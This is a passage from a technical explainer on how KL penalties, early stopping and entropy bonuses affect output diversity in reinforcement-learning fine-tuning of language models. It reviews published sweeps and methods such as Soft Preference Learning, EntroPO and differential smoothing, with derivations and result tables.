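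Suppose the reference gives two responses equally often and one earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the better response 2.7 times as often. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Small errors in the reward grow in the same way, so at β = 0.001 a reward model that overrates a response by 0.01 makes it 22,000 times as likely as it should be.

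This formula applies to the earlier example, where raters split 80 to 20 and β = 0.1 gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the probability. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. At β = 0.01, even a 51 to 49 split becomes 98 to 2. Keeping the minority's choice above 5% in the 80 to 20 case would require a β of at least 0.47.

If two responses earn the same reward, the second term is zero, so no value of β changes the ratio of their probabilities. This is usually the case in mathematics and code, where every correct answer earns 1.

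With a right-or-wrong reward, then, β only moves probability between right and wrong answers, and most of that movement happens at fairly high values:

| Correct answers in the reference | β at which the optimal policy is 99% correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.218 |
| 10% | 0.147 |
| 1% | 0.109 |
| 0.1% | 0.087 |
| one in a million | 0.054 |

Below about 0.05, all values of β have almost the same optimal policy. A sweep from 0.03 down to 0.001 may still give different results, but the differences must come from how training proceeds.

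When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, a single β can make two responses equally likely, provided that the rarer one earns more:

β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two modes, or peaks of probability. The common mode has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, while the rare mode has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The modes are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132.

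| β | Probability of the rare mode ÷ probability of the common mode |
|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.132 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 11 billion |

Each mode has at least a tenth of their combined probability down to β = 0.061, but at slightly lower values the common one has almost none. Balancing more modes is harder. A third mode with a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −8 would be only 13% as likely as each of the other two at β = 0.132, and no β could make it as likely as the second, because the two have the same reward.

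The title of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026) overstates the paper's mathematical results. The abstract lists low regularisation strength (low β) and equal verifiable rewards as the settings in which probability tends to concentrate in one region. Low β does create concentration, but equal rewards only preserve any concentration already in the reference policy. If the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers, the optimal policy does too.

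### Why "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" mislead

Textbooks often call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering, so the choice of reverse KL might seem to explain the loss of variety. The labels come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, such as a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, because it heavily penalises probability in the gap between the peaks. Minimising forward KL stretches the curve across both, because it heavily penalises missing either peak.

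If the fitted distribution can have two peaks, both divergences fall to zero when it matches the target, and the contrast between them disappears. GX-Chen and colleagues show this in simulations that fit first a bell curve and then a distribution that can take any shape. A language model is much closer to the second case.

The labels also describe the distance to a target, while the penalty measures distance from the reference. As derived earlier, training with a reverse KL penalty minimises the reverse KL from the policy to π_opt. A flexible policy therefore ends up with as many peaks as π_opt, and that number depends on the reward, the reference and β.

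A forward KL penalty leads to a different optimal policy from a reverse one, but not necessarily a diverse one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the optimal policy at β = 0.001 gives the better response 99.5% of the time. That ratio of about 200 to one is far less extreme than the 10⁴³ to one under a reverse penalty, but the policy still rarely gives the other response. When the rewards are equal, a forward penalty keeps the reference's ratio between the two responses, as a reverse penalty does.

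### Sweeps from 2023 and 2024

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a higher β would restore variety to their summariser, and found that it reduced both the quality of the summaries and their per-input diversity. They had reason to expect more diversity, since a higher β keeps the policy closer to the supervised model, whose summaries of a given post varied much more.

Diversity can't keep falling as β rises, because a strong enough penalty keeps the policy at the supervised model and so preserves that model's diversity. Over some range of β, diversity can fall even at the optimum. In the two-mode example, raising β from 0.132 to 0.5 turns an even split into 80 to 20. But that happens when the reference is lopsided, and here the reference was the more varied of the two models. Diversity might start to rise again at higher values of β, or the runs may have ended far from their optima.

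In *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023), a KL penalty preserved output diversity, as most people would expect. The method replaces PPO with supervised learning. It repeatedly samples completions from a 7B LLaMA model, keeps those that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes on them with the KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0, the model earned the highest rewards, but its completions became very similar. With 0.35, it earned slightly less, and its completions were hardly more alike than the original model's.

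*SuperHF* also swept the coefficient from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds, starting either from the pretrained model or from an instruction-tuned one. Starting from the instruction-tuned model gave both high reward and low similarity over a wider range of coefficients. These results are only partly comparable with those of Kirk and colleagues, because the penalty in *SuperHF* is forward KL, which heavily penalizes dropping a response. Its similarity score also compares completions of prompts from the same dataset, so it mainly detects repetition across prompts.

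*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) swept β for a model that writes prompts meant to provoke bad answers from another model. A varied set of such prompts exposes more weaknesses. No value of β gave prompts that were both effective and varied compared with those from the paper's own method, which adds rewards for novelty. This agrees with the theory, because a KL penalty, unlike a novelty reward, cannot raise a rare attack above a common one that works equally well.

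### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found the opposite of Kirk and colleagues' result. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity more than raising the sampling temperature during training did. These two values are too close together to show much about the shape of the whole curve.

The clearest evidence that the penalty preserves variety comes from a much smaller model. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a random graph with 100 nodes. They first fine-tuned it on ten example paths for each training pair of start and end points, then trained it with policy gradient, using a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. They measured diversity as the number of distinct correct paths in 100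 samples for the same pair.

Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its diversity kept falling until it gave only one path per pair. Accuracy on new pairs then fell too. With a penalty, the model kept much more of its diversity but never reached full training accuracy. Higher coefficients made the final model more diverse and less accurate.

Wang and colleagues also prove why diversity keeps falling after accuracy is perfect. Once every sampled path is valid, the average update is zero, but each update still raises the probability of the path the model happened to sample, so the model is more likely to sample and reinforce that path again. On average, the policy never moves closer to an even spread over the valid next steps. A KL penalty opposes this drift by pulling the probabilities back towards the reference.

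GX-Chen and colleagues saw collapse in a task simple enough to check by hand. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They used several seeds and several values of β from 0.001 upwards. All but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model gave more often.

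This collapse is not optimal under the objective. Both answers earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps the reference's ratio between them, and a run that settles on 2 even reverses that ratio. Some of the collapse must therefore come from the training process, as in the planning study, and β was too low to counteract it. GX-Chen and colleagues address this by modifying the reward so that the optimal policy gives all good answers equally often.

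Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested the penalty where collapse is most likely. They trained a 1.5B reasoning model on programming problems, rewarding it for its own certainty instead of checking its programs. They compared β = 0 with β = 0.005 for four measures of certainty. The table gives accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems.

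| Reward | Peak, β = 0 | Peak, β = 0.005 | End of run, β = 0 | End of run, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% | 15.0% | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| Token-level entropy | 16.6% | 16.0% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| Trajectory-level entropy | 15.1% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% | 15.9% | 13.3% | 14.1% |

The penalty slowed the collapse but did not stop it. With probability disparity as the reward, per-token entropy ended at 0.318 with the penalty and 0.005 without it, compared with about 0.92 in a healthy run. Responses still shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 1,000 and 1,500 in all four penalised runs.

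The largest gain in the table, for self-certainty, is partly due to the run without a penalty ending at step 200 and the run with one ending at step 80. By step 90, the unpenalised model's responses had already fallen below 1,000 tokens, compared with 1,460 at the end of the penalised run, so the two were closer at equal training time than their final accuracies suggest.

With trajectory-level entropy as the reward, a small β cannot prevent collapse. The reward is the average log-probability of the response's tokens, so maximising it minimises entropy. If the KL penalty is also a per-token average, the reward acts as an entropy bonus with η = −1. For responses of a fixed length and any β below 1, the best policy then always gives the response that is most probable under the reference. A β of 0.005 is 200 times smaller than this threshold, although rescaling the reward, as GRPO does, would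 shift the threshold.

GRPO with rewards from real test cases did not collapse, even at β = 0. After 100 steps its responses still averaged about 5,300 tokens, and accuracy had reached 15.4%.

### Why the sweeps disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how diversity was measured. Wang and colleagues counted only correct paths, Kirk and colleagues compared all 16 summaries of a post, and Jin and colleagues recorded entropy per token. A higher β keeps more of the reference model's errors as well as its good answers. At the optimum for a right-or-wrong reward, β changes the total entropy but not how often each correct answer appears relative to the other correct answers, so in the same runs β could appear to affect diversity under one measure but not under another.

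The effect of the penalty also depends on the reference model. Wang and colleagues point out that if the reference rarely takes a valid step, the penalty keeps that step from disappearing but also from becoming common. The penalty preserves useful variety and can improve results on new problems when the reference is capable, but it mostly holds back learning when the reference is weak. This explanation fits Mukobi and colleagues' finding that a wider range of coefficients works well after instruction tuning.

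Rewards differ in how strongly they push towards a single answer. A graded reward can give different scores to responses that people would consider equally good, and with a small β the model almost always produces the highest-scoring one. A certainty reward favours collapse directly. A right-or-wrong reward does neither at the optimum, but the choice of algorithm then matters. The drift in the planning study depends on rewarding every correct sample, but GRPO makes no reward-driven update when all the samples for a prompt are correct, because each reward then equals the group's mean.

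The length of training may matter most. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy's reverse KL is σ²/(2β²). With σ = 1 and β = 0.05, the value that Kirk and colleagues normally used, this is 200 nats. A run that stops at 20 nats is far from the optimum. There, β mainly slows the policy's movement away from the reference, and its effect on diversity depends as much on the learning rate and the number of steps as on the formula for π_opt.

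### Stopping early instead

If most runs end before they converge, a developer might drop the KL penalty and stop training sooner instead. Early stopping is equivalent to the penalty for an ideal learner that, at each step, multiplies the probability of every response by exp(αr) and renormalizes. After t steps, the policy is the reference reweighted by exp(αtr), which is the optimal policy for β = 1/(αt). With α = 0.5, stopping after 20 steps gives the same policy as training to convergence with β = 0.1.

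*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found a similar result in practice. It trained policies with PPO against one reward model and evaluated them with a second, which stood in for human preferences. A KL penalty raised the first model's score at a given KL, but not the second's. On the second model's scores, a penalised run ended where an unpenalised run had been earlier in training. The paper cautions that this result might depend on its training settings.

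Their comparison covers reward and KL but not diversity, where the two methods can differ. If each response has its own adjustable score, the gradient for that score is π(y) [r(y) − average reward]. Ordinary gradient ascent therefore raises common responses faster than rare ones with the same reward, rather than multiplying every probability by exp(αr). In the earlier three-answer example, the base model gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 to the correct answers, A and B, and 0.1 to the wrong answer, C. The table compares the two methods when errors have fallen to 1%.

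| Method | A | B | C | Entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.417 | 0.770 | 0.220 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.071 |
| gradient ascent, stopped early | 0.891 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 0.378 | 0.122 |

The early-stopped policy has the same reward as the penalised policy but less entropy and a larger KL, so the penalised policy dominates it. Stopping later makes the imbalance between A and B worse. When errors reach 0.1%, A is 26 times as likely as B under gradient ascent and still 3.5 times as likely with a penalty. A real network shares its parameters between responses, so the size of this effect will differ, but the example shows that stopping early instead of using a penalty can reduce variety.

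Stopping training early is still useful as a safeguard. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, peak accuracy was about as high without a penalty as with one, so saving the best checkpoint would have provided most of the penalty's benefit to accuracy. In the planning study, stopping when training accuracy first reached 100% would have avoided the later loss of both diversity and test accuracy.

### Choosing the range and spacing of β

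Only the ratio r/β affects the optimal policy, so a range of β from another paper is useful only if the rewards have a similar scale. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), which fine-tunes language models to predict human reading times, used coefficients of 0, 5, 50 and 500 because its reward, a negative mean squared error, was large in magnitude. Even at 500, the model improved on its starting point.

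A better guide is the reward distribution of the reference policy. With the reweighting formulas from the previous section, the developer can choose values of β that are well spread along the frontier before training starts. For normally distributed rewards with σ = 1, the exact values are:

| β | Reverse KL (nats) | Reward gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.125 | 32 | 8 |

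Halving β quadruples the KL, so the values of β should differ by a constant factor, not a constant amount. Dividing β by √2 at each step doubles the KL. The last row is unrealistic because few reward models score any response eight standard deviations above the mean, and real curves flatten before that.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the informative range of β depends on how often the reference model succeeds. If its success rate p is below one half, the optimal policy is right half the time at β = 1/log[(1 − p)/p]. This β is 0.46 when p is 10% and 0.14 when p is 0.1%. Values from about 0.05 to 0.5 therefore cover most of the change in the optimal policy, and sweeping smaller values tests only how well the penalty resists drift during training.

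GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so the same β has a different effective strength on different prompts. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the gap between the scaled rewards for a right and a wrong answer is 1/√(p(1 − p)). This gap is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds 1% of the time, which makes β effectively about five times weaker on the harder prompt.

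Any sweep benefits from a run with β = 0, which shows how much the penalty contributes, and a run with a very high β, which should reproduce the reference model's reward and diversity. If the high-β run doesn't, the penalty or its gradient probably has an error. Each setting also needs several seeds. In Mukobi and colleagues' hyperparameter sweeps, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15% increased their reward, so a single run per β could easily produce a trend by chance. Saving checkpoints throughout training lets us compare runs at equal reward, and comparing each run's final KL with the predicted value shows whether the run came close to its optimum.

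Another option is to choose the KL directly and let software find β. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models did this with a controller:

- error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2
- new β = old β × (1 + K × error)

With K = 0.1, β changes by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. Sweeping the target gives evenly spaced points and doesn't require knowing the reward scale. But the controller changes the objective during training, so the final policy corresponds to a particular β only if β has settled and training has converged.

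## Adding an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus lowers the flattening exponent s below 1, which a KL penalty alone does not do, so rare responses become more likely relative to common ones that earn the same reward. In published experiments, this has increased variety at a given quality, but some of the added entropy has come from wrong answers, and the theory predicts that much of it can come from new wordings.

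### Three ways to implement the bonus

| Where the bonus acts | What the code adds |
|---|---|
| next-token entropy | η times the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position |
| whole-response log-probability | −η log π(y), added to the reward |
| DPO-style loss | a larger weight on log π than on log π_ref |

A bonus on next-token entropy is the simplest kind, because the model already computes the full next-token distribution at every step. But as with the KL penalty, differentiating the sum of next-token entropies ignores how an early token affects the entropy of later ones. Suppose the first token is a or b with equal probability, and that a has one possible continuation while b has 1,000 equally likely ones. The first token already has maximum entropy, so a token-by-token bonus doesn't change its probabilities, and sequence entropy stays at 4.15 nats. It could reach 6.91 nats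 if the policy chose b 99.9% of the time.

The value of η also depends on how the code normalises the loss. If the code averages the bonus over a response's tokens but sums the reward term, it effectively divides η by the response length.

Adding −η log π(y) to the reward avoids the gradient error, as long as the samples come from the current policy and the code treats the log-probability as a constant. But it also makes the reward noisier. If log π(y) has a standard deviation of 30 nats, as in the earlier example of 400-token responses, η = 0.01 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to a reward that may be only 0 or 1.

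GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If the bonus is added before this step and every sample in a group is correct, the rewards differ only through the bonus, and the division scales those differences up to a standard deviation of 1, however small η is. Adding the bonus after the division avoids this.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a variant that uses the base model's log-probability instead of the policy's, giving a reward of r − γ log π0(y) with a KL penalty of strength b. Splitting the KL into cross-entropy and entropy shows that this is the familiar objective with η = γ and β = b − γ. The extra reward for a given response is fixed during training, which makes this variant easier to implement. However, γ must stay below b, because a larger γ makes s negative and training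 then favours responses that are improbable under the base model.

The DPO-style loss comes from Slocum and colleagues, who call their method Soft Preference Learning. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, it is:

−log σ(α log [π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)] − β log [π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)])

Here σ is the logistic function and α = β+η, so setting α = β gives ordinary DPO. The loss has the same optimal policy as the reinforcement learning objective if the data determine the reward of every response. Real data contain only some responses, and the loss does not compute the policy's entropy, so nothing directly controls how the policy spreads probability over the other responses.

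An entropy bonus also changes how DPO weights pairs at the start of training. Ordinary DPO weights every pair equally at first, because the policy equals the reference, so the argument of σ is zero. With the bonus, the argument starts at η log [π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)]. If η = 0.1, a pair's weight in the gradient is 0.993 when the preferred response is 50 nats less probable than the rejected one, and 0.007 when it is 50 nats more probable. Early training therefore concentrates on pairs whose preferred response is less probable under the reference than the rejected one, even if it is less probable only because it is longer.

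### Variety and quality in conversation

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between assistant replies, for 5,000 steps with a batch size of 8. They kept β at 0.1 and trained a separate model for each global temperature α/β of 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2, 4 and 11. In the notation used here, η ran from 0 to 1 and s from 1 to 0.09. They sampled 16 responses from each model to each of 500 held-out prompts.

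They measured quality by win rate on Arena-Hard (a benchmark of 500 mostly technical queries), by the average score from a separate reward model, and by cross-entropy to the reference. They measured diversity by embedding distance and by two ratings from GPT-4o-mini, one for logical disagreement between responses and one for variety of content. Pairing each quality measure with each diversity measure gave nine trade-off curves.

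On all nine, Soft Preference Learning outperformed DPO with a higher token-level temperature. On six it also beat DPO combined with top-k, top-p and min-p sampling, three methods that discard unlikely tokens so that a high temperature produces less nonsense. The comparison is fair on results but not on the training required. Each point for Soft Preference Learning needs its own run, while a user can change the sampling temperature without retraining.

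In a set of 100 short stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model repeatedly used the same name for the doctor. At a token-level temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more, but many contained strings that were not words. Training with α/β = 2 increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage to the text. With 32 responses to each of 60 political statements, both methods produced a wider range of stances than DPO, but only the high token-level temperature made the text incoherent.

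Quality still fell as α/β rose, but even the highest settings did not produce mostly nonsense. The best results came from settings between ordinary DPO and α = 1, the value at which the policy would match the raters' preferences if the reference were neutral. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data is noisy. Raters disagreed on 37% of HH-RLHF comparisons, and where that disagreement is random error, exaggerating the majority's preference works like a majority vote.

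Another likely reason is that raising η with β fixed also weakens the reward, whose multiplier 1/α fell from 10 to 0.9 over the sweep. The nine curves cover only one value of β, and lowering β while raising η might give better trade-offs.

On two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the model less well calibrated than the supervised model it started from. Raising the global temperature reversed this, and raising it further made calibration better than the supervised model's, with similar accuracy.

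### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

For mathematics, Slocum and colleagues used a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback, a broad set of preferences between chat and reasoning answers. They drew 128 answers to each of 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from the harder MATH dataset. They counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct, so their "best-of-N accuracy" is coverage. The table shows results on the hard problems. For GSM8K, these are the problems that Mistral-Instruct-7B needed more than 64 attempts to solve.

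| Method | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 128 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, T = 1 | 1.43% | 48.75% | 0.86% | 27.99% |
| DPO, T = 1.1 | 1.24% | 54.07% | 0.85% | 30.62% |
| DPO, T = 1.2 | 0.59% | 21.66% | 0.35% | 21.31% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 | 1.24% | 58.34% | 0.78% | 29.16% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.2 | 0.91% | 43.07% | 0.85% | 31.91% |

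At α/β = 1.1, coverage on hard GSM8K problems was 9.6 points higher than DPO's, and 4.3 points higher than DPO's at the better of its raised temperatures. The model needed 84 samples to match DPO's coverage with 128. Its accuracy on a single attempt was slightly lower than DPO's, so the gain must come from spreading correct answers over more problems.

The paper's appendix instead attributes the gain to a higher temperature increasing the variance of success rates between problems. But coverage, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, is a concave function of the success rate p, so more variance lowers coverage at a given average p. With 128 attempts, raising p from 0.2% to 0.4% on one problem increases the chance of solving it from 23% to 40%, while lowering p from 30% to 20% on another problem barely changes the chance of solving that one.

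These gains are fragile. The hard problems are a subset of the 200, so a gap of 4.3 points represents fewer than nine problems. With min-p sampling, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard MATH problems. On problems of medium difficulty, ordinary DPO was best at every number of attempts up to 128. An entropy bonus is therefore worth using mainly when the model rarely succeeds and the developer can sample many attempts.

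### Coding agents

Yu and colleagues apply the same split of the KL penalty to agents that fix bugs in a code repository. Their method, EntroPO, treats a whole session of commands and program outputs as one response and sums the log-probabilities of the model's own commands over all turns. One version of the loss compares pairs of sessions, as DPO does. Another, based on KTO, needs less memory because it learns from single sessions labelled as successes or failures.

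They set α to 0.11 and β to 0.1. That makes η only 0.01 and s about 0.91, which is equivalent to the global temperature of 1.1 that gave the best GSM8K result above. The table shows the share of issues Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved on two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues.

| Version of the model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 28.0% |
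| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.8% | 33.9% |
| EntroPO, KTO version | 51.6% | 44.0% |
| EntroPO, KTO version, best of 16 sessions | 59.4% | 49.2% |

Most of these differences include effects other than that of the entropy bonus. The step from supervised fine-tuning to EntroPO also reflects preference learning in general, and the last row depends on a selector that combines tests, a learned verifier and session length. The relevant comparison is with the same multi-turn training without the bonus. EntroPO resolved more issues than that baseline even with one session, and its lead grew with the number of sessions, as expected if the bonus adds variety. Raising the sampling temperature did not give the same benefit.

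Yu and colleagues also argue that the bonus promotes diversity specifically among correct solutions. They prove that, of two solutions with equal positive reward, the one rarer under the reference gains more. But the same proof works for two failed solutions with equal reward, so the objective also spreads probability among failures.

### Why more entropy need not mean more different answers

As the earlier example with two jokes showed, flattening can raise sequence entropy while lowering class entropy. Another constructed example compares flattening with the best way to vary the meanings. Suppose a base model can answer a prompt with three meanings, all equally good:

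- class A is one string with probability 0.5
- class B is forty strings with probability 0.0075 each, or 0.3 in total
- class C is two strings with probability 0.1 each, or 0.2 in total

Flattening with s = 0.5 increases the weight of every rare string relative to common ones. Class B has forty rare strings, so its share rises from 30% to 72%, while A falls from 50% to 15% and C from 20% to 13%.

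| Policy | A | B | C | Sequence entropy | Class entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.27 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Flattened, s = 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| Flattened, s = 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 2.91 | 1.03 | 0.07 |
| Flattened, s = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 3.54 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Equal classes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.56 | 1.10 | 0.07 |

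At s = 0.5, the bonus raises sequence entropy from 2.27 to 3.54 nats but lowers class entropy from 1.03 to 0.78, with a KL of 0.40. A very small bonus raises class entropy slightly, to a peak of about 1.05 near s = 0.9, because it moves probability away from the dominant class A before B becomes dominant. Class entropy drops below its starting value once s is under 0.79.

The policy in the last row gives each class a third of the probability and keeps the base model's proportions within each class. This raises class entropy to 1.10, the maximum for three classes, at a KL of only 0.07. Flattening with s = 0.8 has the same KL but barely changes class entropy.

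The chain rule for KL shows why this is the cheapest way to equalise the classes. Write P(c) and P0(c) for the total probability of class c under the policy and the base model. Then:

KL(π || π0) = KL(P || P0) + Σ P(c) KL(π(· | c) || π0(· | c))

The first term measures changes in how often each class appears, and the second measures changes in wording within the classes. Class entropy depends only on P, so any change in wording adds to the KL without increasing class entropy. The best policy for a given P therefore keeps the base model's wording within each class, which makes the second term zero.

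The remaining problem is to maximise H(P) over three classes, instead of 43 strings, while limiting KL(P || P0). The earlier derivation for whole responses also applies here and gives P(c) proportional to P0(c)^s. At s = 0 the classes are equally likely, and the KL is the average of log [(1/3)/P0(c)] over the three, which is (−0.405 + 0.105 + 0.511)/3 = 0.07.

No choice of β and η produces this policy. With equal rewards, the two controls can only raise every string's probability to the same power s. For the classes to be equally likely, the string in A must go from five times as likely as each string in C to twice as likely, which requires s = 0.43. It must also go from 67 times as likely as each string in B to 40 times as likely, which requires s = 0.88. To produce this policy, the objective would have to refer to the classes, as the explicit diversity rewards in the next section do.

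A cruder implementation, which applies the bonus token by token, may happen to come closer. If the first token determined the class, a bonus with s = 0.5 would flatten that choice regardless of how many strings could follow. The classes would then have probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and class entropy would be 1.08. In most text, though, no single token determines the meaning, and the bonus also acts on every choice of wording.

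### Entropy that goes into wrong answers

Flattening can also make errors more common, as shown earlier, because wrong responses far outnumber right ones. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, derive the consequence for an entropy bonus without a KL penalty. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and there are W possible wrong responses and R right ones, the optimal policy is wrong with probability:

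W / (W + R exp(1/η))

They propose a bonus that counts only the right responses, which they call effective entropy:

H_eff = −Σ π(y) log π(y), summed over correct responses only

For any coefficient up to 1, the ideal policy under this bonus never gives a wrong answer and spreads its probability evenly over all the right ones. Effective entropy equals Z times the entropy among correct answers, minus Z log Z, where Z is the probability of a correct answer. It therefore usually rises with accuracy as well as with diversity. It also treats two different strings as different answers even when they use the same strategy.

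Fu and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on mathematics with GRPO and no KL penalty. The table gives average accuracy and coverage with 32 attempts over six benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B | Coverage, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Coverage, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4% | 70.1% | 58.9% | 77.2% |
| GRPO with an ordinary entropy bonus | 48.7% | 69.5% | 59.2% | 76.9% |
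| GRPO with effective entropy | 50.6% | 71.6% | 61.1% | 78.5% |

The ordinary bonus kept token entropy higher than GRPO alone did but did not improve coverage. Its effects on accuracy were no larger than the variation between training seeds. Late in training, the share of sequence entropy from correct answers sometimes fell. This fall alone does not prove that the bonus spread probability over wrong answers, because the share also depends on accuracy, but the flat coverage also suggests that it did. With another method in the comparison, which reduces the updates from low-probability tokens, token entropy rose sharply after step 150 while accuracy levelled off or declined.

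Part of the accuracy gain from effective entropy comes from reinforcing correct responses and has little to do with entropy. The gradient of effective entropy reinforces each correct response in proportion to −(1 + log π(y)), which is positive for any long response. When Fu and colleagues replaced this factor with a constant, so that every correct response got the same extra reinforcement, the models kept between a third and a half of the gain.

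They tested variety directly on 441 problems that both GRPO and their method, effective entropy, solved at least eight times in 32 attempts. They took eight correct solutions per problem from each model and grouped them by strategy, using embeddings and a threshold checked against human labels. On average, GRPO's solutions fell into 2.31 groups and effective entropy's into 2.68, a difference of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). Higher accuracy cannot explain the difference, because both models contributed the same number of correct solutions. The test did not include the ordinary entropy bonus, so how many strategies it would have added is unknown.

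An ablation in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* gives similar evidence from a different task. Adding −log π of the whole prompt to the reward of a small GPT-2 model slightly increased the prompts' embedding diversity and their success rate at provoking toxic replies. The bonus had no effect on diversity measured by SelfBLEU, a score for how many word sequences each prompt shares with the others. Rewards for being unlike earlier prompts improved diversity on both measures. The ablation used a single weight for the entropy bonus, so a larger one might have done more. But entropy depends only on the current policy, which can remain random while repeating prompts it found long ago.

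### Treating right and wrong answers differently

Gai and colleagues found that the effect of an ordinary entropy bonus depends on how many correct solutions a task has. They estimated this number from 200 problems per task and measured how the bonus changed coverage over eight attempts.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
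| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown, three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the model must combine all the given numbers into an equation that equals a target, and many equations may work. When only one or two answers are correct, spreading probability mostly makes wrong answers more likely. An entropy penalty had the opposite effect to a bonus, helping in mathematics and hurting in Countdown. The comparison covers only four tasks, which differ in more than the number of solutions, but the pattern fits the theory and explains why some other papers have recommended raising entropy and others lowering it.

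Their method, differential smoothing, raises entropy among correct answers and lowers it among wrong ones. In its theoretical form, the reward for a correct answer becomes 1 − γₚ log π0(y), and the reward for a wrong answer becomes γₙ log π0(y). With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy uses a different power of the base model for each group:

- correct answers: π0(y)^(1 − γₚ/β) × exp(1/β)
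- wrong answers: π0(y)^(1 + γₙ/β)

The model in the earlier example gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over a million wrong responses. Flattening the whole distribution, with β = η = 0.1, made it wrong 62% of the time. Flattening only the correct answers by the same amount, with γₚ = 0.1, γₙ = 0 and β = 0.2, reduces the error rate to 0.05%. The first correct answer is still 1.9 times as likely as the second, so the policy keeps all the added variety among correct answers.

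The chain rule also shows why this works, with right and wrong answers as the two classes. Flattening the wrong answers moves the policy further from the base model but changes neither its accuracy nor its variety among correct answers. Restoring the base model's proportions among the wrong answers therefore lowers the KL at no cost. Gai and colleagues state a theorem to the same effect, that some setting of their method is at least as accurate and as diverse as an ordinary bonus within the same KL limit. (The printed inequality for diversity points the wrong way, judging by the paper's own definition.)

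By the same argument, sharpening the wrong answers with γₙ > 0 only adds KL for an ideal learner. But in training, both changes together worked better than either alone, so the sharpening probably helps the learning process rather than improving the final optimum.

The practical version adds the two terms to GRPO's advantages, using the log-probabilities of the policy that generated the samples. On five mathematics benchmarks and three models, it improved on GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points in accuracy and by 0.5 to 6.7 points in coverage with 64 attempts. Gai and colleagues also compared both methods with the base model at up to 8,192 attempts. The table shows the differences in coverage, in points.

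| Attempts | GRPO minus base model | Differential smoothing minus base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.49 | +12.73 |
| 64 | +8.75 | +8.27 |
| 1,024 | +5.14 | +6.81 |
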